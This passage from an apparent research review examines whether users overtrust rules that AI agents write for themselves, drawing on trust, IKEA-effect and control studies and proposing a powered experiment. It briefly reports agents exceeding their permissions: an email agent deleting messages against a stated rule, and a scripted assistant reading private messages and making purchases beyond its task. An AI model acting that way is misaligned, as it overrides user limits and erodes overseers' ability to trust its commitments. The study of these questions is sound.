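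The AI in these scenarios was also checking other people's conduct rather than its own, and participants rated the company or the likely ethical outcome, not the chance that the AI would follow a rule. The idea that an AI has nothing to gain could still influence users of agents and mislead them. Self-interest is the usual reason to worry about a human executive, but an agent can break its rule without any motive. Nobody suggested that Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails for its own benefit. An agent can fail to follow a rule because, for example, a summary drops it or another instruction competes with it.

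### When AI authorship counts against the words

Other research suggests that people trust a message less when AI has helped to write it. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a notice from the managing director dismissing one of their colleagues. Participants who learned that the director had used ChatGPT to draft the notice trusted the director less than those who saw no mention of AI. Their average trust score was 2.38, compared with 2.81, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

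Schilke and Reimann suggest that people trusted the director less because using ChatGPT made his way of working seem less typical, which made him seem less committed to his job and less authentic. The ratings fit this account, but the experiment changed only whether people learned about his use of ChatGPT, so the order of the steps remains uncertain. In separate written interviews, people who disapproved of a manager's using ChatGPT to screen job applicants complained that she was "taking the easy route" or outsourcing her job.

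People are especially likely to object to AI use in a dismissal notice, because most would want a human to take some trouble over it, but the same researchers had already found similar effects in other settings. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% after the designers disclosed using it. Trust fell even among people who often used AI themselves.

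In all of these cases, people lost trust in a human who had handed over part of a job. An agent that writes its own rule hasn't handed anything over, so people can't accuse it of shirking. But they might still think that words written without effort are weak evidence of the writer's commitment. That reasoning applies at least as well to an agent, which can write a solemn promise in a few seconds and an equally solemn promise to do the opposite just as quickly.

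Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, tested how people respond to promises that take so little effort to make. They had 1,082 people play an online version of Charness and Dufwenberg's game, in which a first player decides whether to trust a second. In one version, second players could write a message to the first player beforehand. In another, they could either write a message or send one of five promises that ChatGPT had generated. First players in this version knew that such promises were available, but messages weren't labeled to show who had written them. In an earlier test, people could not reliably tell ChatGPT's messages from human ones.

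| | Own messages only | ChatGPT promises also available |
|---|---|---|
| Second players who made a promise | 56% | 82% |
| First players who trusted after a promise | 62% | 57% |
| Generosity that first players expected after a promise | 63% | 57% |
| Second players who were generous after promising | 79% | 78% |
| All second players who were generous | 66% | 76% |

About nine in ten of the people who made a promise in the second version used a ready-made one. First players seem to have become a little more sceptical as a result, though the fall in expected generosity from 63% to 57% narrowly misses statistical significance. The scepticism may also have spread to promises that people had written themselves, which 58% of first players trusted when ChatGPT was an option. That was still higher than the 42% who trusted their partner when no messages were possible.

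The scepticism was unjustified, because people kept the promises that ChatGPT had drafted just as often as their own. Bogliacino and colleagues had predicted that less trustworthy players would delegate the writing, but found no sign of it. When humans wrote all the messages, first players who had received a promise estimated that 63% of all second players would be generous, close to the actual 66%. When ChatGPT was available, they estimated 57%, which was 19 points below the actual 76%. If generosity is treated as compliance, the possibility of AI authorship lowered expected compliance while observed compliance rose, which is the reverse of overtrust.

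The trust game results don't apply directly to self-written rules. In the game, a person outsources the wording of a promise but still has to keep it, and the recipient wonders whether the sender means words that something else may have written. When an agent writes a rule for itself, the AI both writes the rule and is bound by it.

The comparison might even favour the agent. If people are wary of commitments that the bound party didn't write, they should worry about rules that a user writes for the agent rather than rules the agent writes for itself. This is speculative, but distrust of AI-drafted promises need not imply distrust of rules that an AI drafts for itself.

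In *Do we trust social robots?*, Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2020) adapted the same game so that the promise could come from a robot designed to express emotions. The later journal version, *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (2021), reports that the promise increased people's trust in the robot, but only among those who saw it as very similar to a human. The researchers found a similar pattern when a real person took the robot's place, but not when a plain computer box did.

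This is the closest match to an agent that commits itself, and it suggests that a machine's promise works only on people who see the machine as capable of making one. It is hard to know whether people see a text agent that way. It looks more like the computer box, but it converses far better than the robots of 2021. If the result carries over, the effect of a self-written rule will vary a lot between users, and an agent with a name, a personality and a habit of apologising should benefit more from its promises than one that just prints "rule saved".

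### Three competing predictions

The evidence supports three different readings of a self-written rule, and they predict different patterns of expected compliance.

When an agent writes a rule, users may infer that it accepts the rule, or at least that it is now set up to follow it. The work on correspondence bias and on self-generated behaviour makes this plausible. If so, users will expect more compliance with a rule when the agent wrote it than when they wrote the same words themselves. The effect should be largest for unprompted rules, because nobody appears to have asked for them. It should shrink if users learn that the agent's standing instructions tell it to write down a rule after every mistake, but correspondence bias implies that it will shrink less than is warranted. A user who makes this inference would have seen the "hard rule" in Yue's case as evidence that the agent had understood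 and accepted the point.

Alternatively, users may treat the rule as just generated text, and so as no evidence of what the agent will do. They will then consider what the rule says and where the agent has stored it, and will expect the same compliance whoever wrote it. They might expect less compliance with the agent's version if they regard it as an empty promise, as some players in the trust game may have done. Users should be more likely to see a rule as just text after watching an agent break one it wrote.

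Finally, users may see a good draft as a sign of competence. An agent that comes up with "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute" appears to have worked out what went wrong and how to prevent it. Users can believe that the agent understands the problem without thinking it has committed itself to anything. This belief should matter most for rules that take judgement to apply, such as "archive newsletters unless they are relevant to my work", and least for a flat ban on deleting. It should also extend to rules the user wrote, because an agent that understands the task well ought to be better at following those too.

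| Change in what the user sees | Authorship as endorsement | Authorship as text generation | Authorship as competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, rather than the user, wrote the same rule | Expectations rise | No change, or a fall | Expectations rise |
| The agent wrote the rule unprompted, rather than from dictation | Rise | No change | Rise, because the agent worked out the content |
| The agent correctly explains a rule that the user wrote | Little change | Little change | Rise |
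| The agent has written one good rule, and the user now judges a different rule of their own | Little change | No change | Rise |

An experiment that only compared a rule labelled as the user's with the same rule labelled as the agent's could not show whether users infer endorsement or competence, because either inference would raise their expectations of the agent. Asking the agent to explain a rule that the user wrote would help to separate the two. If a correct explanation raises expectations as much as the agent's authorship does, users are probably responding to signs that the agent understands the rule. If authorship raises them more, users are more likely to be treating the rule as a commitment.

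One user may take an agent's rule as a promise while another dismisses it as autocomplete. Their reactions could cancel out, so that the average shows no authorship effect. The robot's promise worked only on people who saw the robot as humanlike, which is a reason to look for such differences before concluding that authorship doesn't matter.

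## Does helping to draft the rules change the user's trust?

Users and agents write many rule files together. The agent proposes some lines, the user cuts a few and rewords others, and the agent tidies up the result. People often judge things differently when they have helped make them, so helping to draft the rules that are supposed to constrain an agent could change how much a user trusts it.

Helping to draft the rules may lead a user to value them more, to like the agent more, or to expect it to comply more often. These effects are easy to confuse, but only the last can amount to overtrust. The three may well occur together, but a parent can be proud of the bedtime rules she negotiated with her six-year-old, and adore the child, without expecting the child to follow them. Most studies of self-made things measure how much people value or like the thing, and there is much less evidence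 about what they expect from it.

### The IKEA effect

The IKEA effect is the tendency to value a thing more because one helped make it. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named it in *The IKEA Effect* and demonstrated it with storage boxes, origami and Lego. In their first experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black IKEA box or inspected a ready-made one, then bid for it with their own money. The researchers then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the box was worth to them.

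Students who had built the box bid 63% more for it than the others did and liked it more (3.81 out of 7, against 2.50). The boxes were identical and the instructions didn't allow customization, so the builders were not paying for a design that suited them better. Later experiments found similar gaps.

| Item | Average bid by people who made it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Storage box | $0.78 | $0.48 from people given the same box ready-made |
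| Origami frog or crane | $0.23 | $0.05 from other people for the same origami |
| Lego set | $0.84 | $0.42 from the same people for their partner's set |
| Storage box, later experiment | $1.46 | $0.59 from people who had to stop two steps before the end |

People who folded origami valued their amateur work almost as highly as other bidders valued origami by experts (27 cents). They also seem to have thought that everyone else would agree. In a small follow-up, 14 students bid an average of 19 cents for their own cranes and guessed that a typical student would bid 21 cents. They were fond of their own work and also mistaken about how others would value it. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that making something distorts people's expectations, but the mistake was about what others would pay, and nobody asked the builders whether their boxes would hold together.

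The effect depended on people finishing the product and keeping it intact. Among Lego builders who had to take their sets apart before bidding, the gap between bids for their own set and for their partner's was 14 cents instead of 42, and was no longer statistically significant. People who had to stop two steps before finishing a box bid less than half as much as people who finished, although they had all the parts and could easily have finished it at home. Norton and colleagues conclude that working on something makes people value it more only when the work succeeds.

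A replication supports the main effect but leaves more doubt about whether it depends on finishing the work. In *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017) tested 103 students in Germany, using bracelets woven from small rubber bands. According to the full results in Barth's doctoral dissertation (2019), students who wove a bracelet bid €1.65 for it on average, while students who chose a ready-made one and wrote about it bid €0.29. The weavers also felt much more psychological ownership, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in bids. Other students learned that the company might put their designs into production. They bid €2.06 if they kept their bracelet intact and €0.66 if they had to take it apart. Those whom an assistant interrupted halfway bid €1.53, which was not reliably lower than €2.06. But each group had only about 20 students,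 so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of leaving the work unfinished.

It is hard to say when a rule file is finished. A user may feel the work is complete once they save the file, even though the agent keeps adding lines for months. A serious breach might spoil the feeling of success, much as taking apart the Lego did, but nobody appears to have tested this.

The published experiments probably exaggerate the size of the effect. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, combined 45 of them and found that making a product raised its value to the maker by 0.57 standard deviations on average. After an adjustment for weak results that may never have been published, the figure fell to 0.38. The effect was only 0.29 for digital products that people assembled without customising, and the data were compatible with no effect. It was 0.63 for digital products that people could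 customise, such as a rule file. However, some of this extra value is deserved, because rules that a user has adapted to her own inbox may be better for her than anyone else's.

### Making things with an AI

Norton and colleagues thought joint work might weaken the effect by spreading ownership among the contributors. They had human contributors in mind, such as volunteer programmers. Two later experiments suggest that some of the effect remains when the other contributor is an AI.

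Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann (2024), in *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*, had 174 people in Germany create images with an image generator. Participants valued the images more when creating them had taken more human effort. Nemeth and Czuprak (2025), in *The IKEA effect in human-AI collaboration*, ran a randomised trial on texts produced with ChatGPT. Participants who had worked on the text preferred it, were more satisfied with ChatGPT, and would have paid more for both.

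This spillover from the product to the tool could matter for rules because an agent that helps write them also has to follow them, whereas ChatGPT has no further role once an advertisement is written. Any goodwill from the drafting therefore goes to the agent whose compliance is in question. Still, being satisfied with ChatGPT as a writing partner is very different from believing that it will follow instructions. Participants could also steer the text towards their own tastes, and a better fit may explain some of their satisfaction.

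Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?*, tested whether people feel more empathy for a robot after assembling it. Forty people in Japan spent about 45 minutes building a dog-shaped Lego robot, either alone or with a partner. Before and after, they answered 12 questions about their empathy for it, such as whether they would want to protect it if others took advantage of it. The average score rose from 34.85 to 38.40 on a scale from 12 to 60. It rose about as much whether people worked alone or with a partner, but groups of 20 were too small to rule out that sharing the work weakens the effect.

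Building the robot may not have caused the increase in empathy. Everyone in the study built one, so there was no comparison group that only spent an hour with it. Participants had also seen the robot only on video when they first answered the questions, but had operated it by the time they answered again. Tsumura and Yamada did not ask whether participants trusted the robot.

Their review of earlier work mentions a study in which Wald and colleagues did look at trust. They let people customise a chatbot and found no direct effect on how much people trusted it. Trust seemed to depend on whether customising made the chatbot appear more human. This fits the earlier finding that a robot's promise increased trust only among people who saw the robot as very similar to a human. If joint drafting works the same way, a long, friendly exchange about the rules might increase trust more than the editing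 itself.

### Can people value something without expecting more of it?

*MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022) gives the best evidence that attachment and expectation can vary independently. In this experiment, each participant built one of two investment portfolios by adjusting the mix of assets until it matched a given target, then judged both. Participants owned both portfolios and had the same information about each. Because the portfolios differed in risk and return, the researchers chose at random which one each participant built.

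Participants found the task rather complex, enjoyed it and were proud of finishing it. They felt more attached to the portfolio they had built than to the other one, but they valued it only 0.14% more, and the true difference is unlikely to exceed about half a percent. They did not expect their own portfolio to earn more or to be less risky. Their beliefs about the two portfolios still did not differ systematically after new price information arrived.

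People want a rule file, like a portfolio, for its results. If the finding carries over, users who help write rules will feel that the rules are theirs but won't expect the agent to follow them any better. However, the investors had figures for risk and return, while few users have figures for how often an agent follows a rule, so users' feelings may influence their expectations more.

Pelled also tested whether working on a text makes people believe it more. In the last of three experiments, 534 adults either read a paragraph about the benefits of sunscreen or put its scrambled pieces back in order. People who solved a difficult version of the puzzle rated the paragraph slightly higher than people who only read it (6.04 against 5.79). But assembling the paragraph did not reliably increase overall agreement with it. People who thought better of the text tended to agree with it more, but among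 those who thought equally well of it, people who had put in more effort agreed slightly less. In an earlier experiment, students who assembled a persuasive text agreed with it less than students who only read it.

A user who has polished the line "Never delete an email without asking" may likewise be pleased with the wording but no more convinced that the agent will ask. Together, the portfolio and sunscreen experiments make the IKEA effect a weak reason to expect overtrust, even if it is a good reason to expect users to be attached to their rules.

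### Control over a system

Helping to draft the rules also gives users a feeling of control, and there is more evidence that this affects trust. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had found that people often refuse to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they asked people to predict students' test scores and offered them a statistical model's forecasts. About a third chose to rely on the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could make limited adjustments. People were almost as willing to use the model when they could move a forecast by two percentile points as when they could move it by ten.

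People who could adjust the forecasts were also more likely to expect the model to perform better than they would, although the model itself had not changed. By analogy, a user who can alter a few words of an agent's draft might think better of the agent regardless of how it behaves.

This result may not carry over to agents, for two reasons. First, the model forecast better than most people, so the extra reliance corrected a mistake. Whether the same boost would lead users to overtrust an agent depends on how sceptical they were to start with. Second, participants could change the forecast itself, for example by raising it two points, whereas a user who edits a rule changes only the model's input.

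In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein asked students intrusive personal questions and varied how much control they had over the publication of their answers. Students with more control were more willing to disclose sensitive information, even when strangers were at least as likely to see it. Brandimarte and colleagues call this the control paradox, because a protective measure can leave people more exposed if it makes them take bigger risks. The students seem to have focused on whether they controlled the release of the information and neglected what other people could do with it afterwards.

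Someone who drafts rules for an agent is in a similar position. She controls what the file says, but what happens to her inbox depends on the model's output. If control over the text makes her comfortable, she may give the agent access that she would otherwise have withheld. This would suggest that she expects the agent to comply more, although people might also take the risk because they feel responsible for the outcome and want to control it themselves.

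Controls can reassure people even when they don't work. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for adjusting a social media feed. Some settings worked, and others changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with their feeds when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When a feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

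Such placebo settings probably work best where results are hard to check. Users cannot easily tell whether a feed really contains more news from close friends, or whether an agent is "prioritising important emails". A ban on deleting is easier to check, because the user can look in the trash folder. The self-blame could matter more than the satisfaction, because it would let trust survive a failure. A user who concludes "I must have worded it badly" will rewrite the rule and carry on, without asking whether the agent reliably follows written rules. She will sometimes be right about the wording, because vague rules do make agents less likely to comply.

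In *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026), letting people request changes to an AI-made app had no detectable effect on how much they felt the app was theirs, how satisfied they were or whether they intended to use it. The experiment had 300 participants who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. A language model built a small app to help 240 of them, and half of those 240 could ask for changes in ordinary language. People who requested more changes gave lower ratings, perhaps because people who disliked their app had more to fix, but participants also said that they struggled to put what they wanted into words. Participants felt more ownership when the model built the app around their stated interests.

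These results may differ because people could see straight away whether the app had improved, while users of the social media feed could not easily tell whether a setting had worked. Drafting rules combines the two situations. A user who asks for a stricter rule sees the new wording within seconds, but may not find out for weeks whether the agent's behaviour has changed. If this explanation is right, joint drafting could easily make users feel more in control than they are, but no experiment has tested it with rules.

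### When the AI writes most of the text

The IKEA effect requires the user to do some work, and an agent that drafts the rules does most of that work. People tend to feel less ownership of text that an AI wrote for them, just as they felt less attached to personal goals that an AI wrote.

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Fiona Draxler and colleagues had people use an AI to write postcards. According to Joshi and Vogel's summary in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership when Writing* (2026), when the AI wrote the whole message, people did not feel much ownership of it, but they did not publicly name the AI as its author either. Draxler and colleagues also found that people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

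The length of a user's request seems to matter as well. In an earlier experiment, Joshi and Vogel had people write prompts of between 3 and 150 words for an AI that turned them into short stories. The longer the prompt, the more the writer felt that the story was theirs. In 2026 they tried to encourage longer prompts by making short ones tedious to submit. People who wrote a short prompt had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The 29 participants wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership, but they always used the ordinary interface first, so practice may have contributed. In a follow-up with 30 people, the AI suggested ways to expand the prompts. The prompts got longer again, but ownership did not increase, perhaps because people did not count the AI's ideas as their own.

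On this evidence, a user who types a nine-word prompt like "Write yourself a rule so this doesn't happen again" should feel very little ownership of the rule the agent writes, and accepting the agent's suggested improvements may not add much.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, found a similar loss in professional writing. Their 176 participants wrote an email without help, a proposal with an AI suggesting sentences, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach. On a 7-point scale, they felt about a point less ownership of the proposal than of the email, and 0.85 points less of the cover letter. Some of this may reflect the tasks, since a proposal on an assigned subject could feel less personal than an email. But for half of the participants, the AI imitated a sample of their own writing, and they felt 0.43 points more ownership than the rest, even though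 they accepted more of the AI's text.

An agent with a long memory of its user could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If it has picked up her phrases and writes rules in her style, she may come to regard the rules as her own, including ones she never thought about.

Users who feel less ownership of a rule don't necessarily trust the agent less, because feeling that a rule is theirs is different from expecting the agent to follow it. A user who doesn't see a rule as her own may see it as the agent's, and might then take it as a sign that the agent has accepted the constraint. Trust could therefore rise when users are heavily involved in drafting, because they feel in control, and also when they are barely involved, because they believe the agent has committed itself.

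### Who gets the credit and who feels responsible?

Ahmed and colleagues report a finding by He and colleagues that the credit people assign for joint work depends on the kind of contribution, its size and who took the initiative. People can also be generous to machines, as when they gave the robot Robovie about half of the credit for a rock garden.

Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own work and one that did not. Sixty-four people described at least one. They tended not to feel that the work was theirs when they had only approved what the AI produced. One person who had reviewed the output felt "in the loop" but said "I wasn't in charge". People did feel the work was theirs when they had led it, even if they lacked the skill to do it alone. For the task that felt like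 their own, only 42% were sure they could have done it without AI, compared with 63% for the task that did not.

Understanding the work mattered too. One respondent did not understand most of the code that an AI had written and did not feel responsible for it. Another had kept ownership of AI-written content by giving the model a rule file with writing samples, instructions about tone and "guardrails of what not to say or do", which seems to have made the model's later output feel more like the respondent's own. Several people felt they had shaped a system into *their* AI. Wei and colleagues recruited through their own networks and mostly reached educated, heavy users of AI, so the survey offers some evidence of how people think about joint work but not of how common each view is.

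The party responsible for a rule's wording may not be the one responsible for the outcome. A user who feels that she wrote the rule may blame her wording when the agent breaks it, as users of the placebo settings did, while a user who only approved it may blame the agent. Blaming the agent may be fairer, but it also leaves nobody maintaining the file, because the user does not feel responsible for it and a missing rule does not harm the agent.

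### Two users

Suppose Priya and Tom each ask an email agent to draft rules before they connect it to their inbox. Both agents produce the same 12 lines, including "Ask before deleting any email." Priya spends 40 minutes rewriting most of the lines, removing two and adding an exception for newsletters. Tom reads the first few, thinks they look sensible and clicks "approve". The predictions below about what happens next are untested, since no known experiment has followed users like these.

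Priya will probably overvalue her rules. She has put in effort, finished the job and adapted the result to her own needs, which tend to produce a strong IKEA effect. She may rate her file above a colleague's equally good one and be slow to replace it with a better template. She may also like the agent more after working with it. It is less certain that she will expect the agent to comply more. The portfolio experiment suggests that attachment alone will not raise her expectations, but the forecasting experiment suggests that being able to make changes might. If the agent then deletes something without asking, she is likely to start by rewording the rule.

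Editing could also make Priya less trusting. As she goes through the 12 rules line by line, she may notice how much they leave to the agent's judgement, or how easily two of them could conflict. Knowing the rules also helps her recognise when the agent breaks one. Some of her extra confidence may be justified if her edits replaced vague rules with specific ones that the agent follows more often.

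Tom may not know his rules. He will probably feel little ownership of them and forget most of what he read. It makes little sense to ask whether he overtrusts the agent to keep the ninth rule if he doesn't know that rule exists. More likely, he believes in a general way that the agent has sensible rules, and he assumes the details match what he would have wanted. The draft requires the agent to ask before deleting but does not mention archiving. If Tom assumes it covers both, he is expecting the agent to follow a rule that nobody wrote, and the agent could archive half of his inbox without asking while keeping all 12 rules.

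Tom may not trust the agent much. He might have approved the rules quickly because he plans to use the agent only for newsletters. Comparing people who choose to edit with people who choose to approve therefore would not show whether editing changes trust, since careful people probably edit more and may already differ in how much they trust software. A fair test would randomly assign people to edit or approve, and give each approver the finished file of one of the editors, so that both had the same rules. The researchers could then ask both how often they expected the agent to follow each rule. They should also ask about a few rules that are not in the file, because Tom's mistake would not show up otherwise.

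## Has overtrust in self-written AI rules been measured?

No published experiment appears to have measured whether people overtrust rules that an AI agent helped write for itself. A direct test would show people the same rule under different authors' names, ask how often they expect the agent to follow it, and then count how often the agent does. Researchers have run related studies, for example by varying where an AI's rules come from or by letting people edit an agent's plans, but nobody seems to have compared an agent's own rule with the same rule from someone else.

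### Human-made and machine-learned rules

In *In AI We Trust?*, Liu (2021) had 491 people use a website that supposedly used AI to either spot fake news or assess personality. Depending on the version, the AI followed rules made by humans or rules it had learned from data. The website gave a real explanation of its decisions, something that only looked like an explanation, or nothing.

People felt less like they were dealing with a social being when the AI had learned its own rules. This was associated with more uncertainty about its decisions and less trust. Explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust for both kinds of AI, though apparently in different ways.

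The origin of an AI's rules can therefore affect trust, and in this case a machine origin reduced it. If people overtrusted rules because an AI wrote them, one would expect the opposite. However, machine-learned rules are very different from written instructions in a rule file. They are patterns that a system extracts from examples, and people often cannot read them. They also produce the AI's decisions, so the AI cannot break them the way an agent breaks an instruction. Liu's participants were judging whether the AI would decide well, while the user of an email agent wants to know whether it will follow the rules it wrote.

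Liu's explanation for the lower trust might even imply higher trust in agents. An agent that writes "I will show you the plan first" probably seems more like a social being than a website that applies a programmer's rules. If that impression increases trust, a self-written rule could increase it too. Liu's experiment also came out a year before ChatGPT, when few people had used an AI that could write a rule in plain English.

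### Trust in an agent's plans

The best evidence on whether people trust what an agent writes about its own next actions comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* by He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025). In the experiment, 248 people supervised an assistant through six simulated errands, such as booking flights and repaying a credit card. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. It wrote a step-by-step plan for each errand and then carried it out. About half of the participants could edit the plans and the rest could not, and about half of each group could correct the assistant's actions along the way. The researchers picked three errands for which the assistant's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

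Participants answered yes or no when asked if they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome. Whether or not they could edit the plan, their answers matched its quality only about half the time, because most of them trusted nearly every plan. One wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." He and colleagues had expected editing to make people more critical, as debugging does, so that they would trust the good plans and distrust the flawed ones.

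The published figures allow a rough comparison between trust and results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plans nor correct the actions.

| Errand | Assistant's plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
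| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of these people trusted the plan and 54% of the runs succeeded. This gap is consistent with overtrust but doesn't establish it, because people answered yes or no instead of estimating the plan's chance of success. Someone who thinks a plan has a 60% chance of working may answer yes, as may someone who is certain it will work.

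The table also shows why the quality of a text is a poor substitute for the agent's record. He and colleagues count trust in the credit card plan as mistaken because the plan was flawed, yet the assistant usually got the right result. They count trust in the Japan plan as well placed because the plan was correct, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that did not fit the request. The Japan errand is closer to the case of a self-written rule, since the agent wrote something sensible and then did something else. Across the experiment, 235 of the 717 runs with a flawless plan still ended with the wrong result. A newer model would probably do better, but people would also have more reason to trust it.

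Editing did not noticeably change how much people trusted the assistant overall, but it was mentally demanding and made them less confident at the planning stage. It also made the correct plans slightly worse on average, although some people repaired the flawed currency plan. This is some evidence against the idea that users who rework an agent's draft will come to trust the agent more. An earlier study found that people relied more on a forecasting model they could adjust. The results may differ because changing a number is quicker and easier than fixing a plan. But He and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a moderate effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

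Because the assistant wrote every plan, this experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted the same plan less if a human had written it. A plan also covers one errand about to start, whereas a rule may have to hold for months, in situations its author never thought of.

### Permissions that users set themselves

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied rules that users write for an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set four rules in advance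 by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who set rules blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action and 54% in the group with model review, though the difference from the model-review group was not reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they said yes two-thirds of the time, compared with 40% for the same seven actions among people who decided on every action. Yet all three groups felt about equally in control.

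The experiment does not show that writing rules made people relax, because the groups differed in several ways at once, and people who set rules saw only the requests that their own "ask" rules sent to them. Yan points out that the experiment compares complete permission designs and does not isolate the effect of writing the rules. The software also enforced every rule, so participants never had to guess whether the assistant would keep one. The result is most useful as a warning that experiments on overtrust have to record what people do as well as how they feel, since people may feel in control while approving most of what they should block.

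### A test that would isolate authorship

*Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, the robot experiment described earlier, shows how to keep the words constant while changing the speaker. A humanoid robot, a computer box and an actress all delivered the same set of messages. The actress wore the robot's hair and clothes and kept her face still to minimize other differences.

A similar experiment could have participants connect an email agent to a simulated inbox, with six short rules for the agent such as "Never delete an email without asking me first." Everyone would get the same rules, but the stated author would be either the participant, the agent that has to follow them, a different AI of similar ability, or a human expert. Half of each group would only read the rules, and the other half would edit them.

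Keeping the text of the rules fixed is difficult because people will not believe they wrote a sentence they have never seen, and editing changes the text. One solution is to let people make only choices that don't affect the meaning. Participants in the user-written group could assemble each rule from ready-made parts, for example by choosing between "ask me first" and "check with me first". Participants who edit rules could make similar changes and reorder the list. The researchers would check beforehand that the agent responds the same way to each version, and would show every group the same mix of versions. Small changes may be enough to have an effect, as they were in the forecasting experiment. However, people would probably feel more ownership of rules they wrote from scratch, so this design may underestimate the effect of writing one's own.

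| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The agent and the participant | The whole authorship effect |
| The agent and a different AI | The effect of the author being the one that must follow the rule |
| A different AI and a human expert | Faith in AI drafting, or distrust of it, compared with expert drafting |
| A human expert and the participant | The effect of handing the job to someone more skilled |
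| Editing and reading, with the same stated author | The effect of taking part |

The experiment needs the group in which a different AI writes the rule, because without it a researcher might attribute the whole authorship effect to the agent writing its own rule. In an invented example, people expect the agent to keep a rule 70% of the time if they wrote it themselves, 76% if an expert wrote it, 75% if a different AI wrote it and 82% if the agent wrote it. The agent's rule gets 12 points more than the users' own. Five of those points also appear when a different AI is the author, so they can't be due to the agent setting a rule for itself. They reflect trust in AI drafting, or perhaps only trust in anyone who seems to know the subject, since the expert's rule scores about the same. The other 7 points appear only when the agent is the author.

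Even those 7 points could reflect a belief that the agent knows its own weaknesses rather than a belief that it has committed itself. Adding the group suggested earlier, in which the agent explains a user's rule, would help separate the two explanations.

The main measure should be participants' estimates of how likely the agent is to follow each rule. Researchers could ask, "Of the next 100 times the agent is about to delete an email, how many times will it ask you first?" and pay a bonus for answers close to the true figure. They should also record which powers participants give the agent, such as archiving, deleting or sending, and how many of its actions participants inspect when each inspection takes time. If researchers assign people to groups at random, other motives, such as granting access because a task needs it or skipping checks out of boredom, should be about equally common in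 each group. A difference between groups would then suggest that the stated author of the rules had an effect.

Participants should rate the quality of the rules separately from what they expect of the agent, for instance by rating how clear each rule is and how well it would protect the inbox if the agent always followed it. An expert's name might make the same sentence seem better written without changing what people expect of the agent, and answers to a single question about "trust in this rule" could not show which of the two had changed.

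A second stage could have the agent break a rule in front of the participant. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot promised to do better and then failed again. That robot lost more trust than one that had not responded to its first failure. If people treat self-written rules as promises, trust in the agent that wrote its own rule should start higher and fall further.

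### How many people would it take?

A small experiment could easily miss the effect or exaggerate it. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect in standard deviations, which measure how much individual answers vary. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a difference of 5 points.

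With *n* people in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that threshold in 80% of repeated experiments, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it. For an effect of 0.2, this means

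0.2 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

*n* = 2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392

so the experiment needs about 400 people per group. An effect of 0.4 would need only 98. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, considers 0.4 a good first estimate of the smallest effect that psychologists care about. But Brysbaert also explains that published effects tend to be too large and that small pilot studies say almost nothing about the true size. Since the existing evidence doesn't even agree on the direction of the authorship effect, planning for a small one is safer.

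A study with four stated authors and 400 people per author would need 1,600 people, half of them readers and half editors. Each group would be large enough for any one comparison between two stated authors, which requires 392 people per group, but correcting for three planned comparisons would raise that requirement to about 525. The sample would also allow a comparison of all readers with all editors.

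Finding out whether editing changes the authorship effect would take a larger sample, because it means comparing two differences. That comparison combines the random error of four groups, so the standard error becomes √(4/*n*). Detecting a change of 0.2 would then take 784 people in each of the four groups, or 6,272 for the full design with eight. Existing studies are much smaller. In the robot experiment, for example, the evidence that a promise increased trust among people who saw the robot as humanlike comes from 10 people who heard a promise and 13 who did not.

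### Why the agent's behaviour has to be measured too

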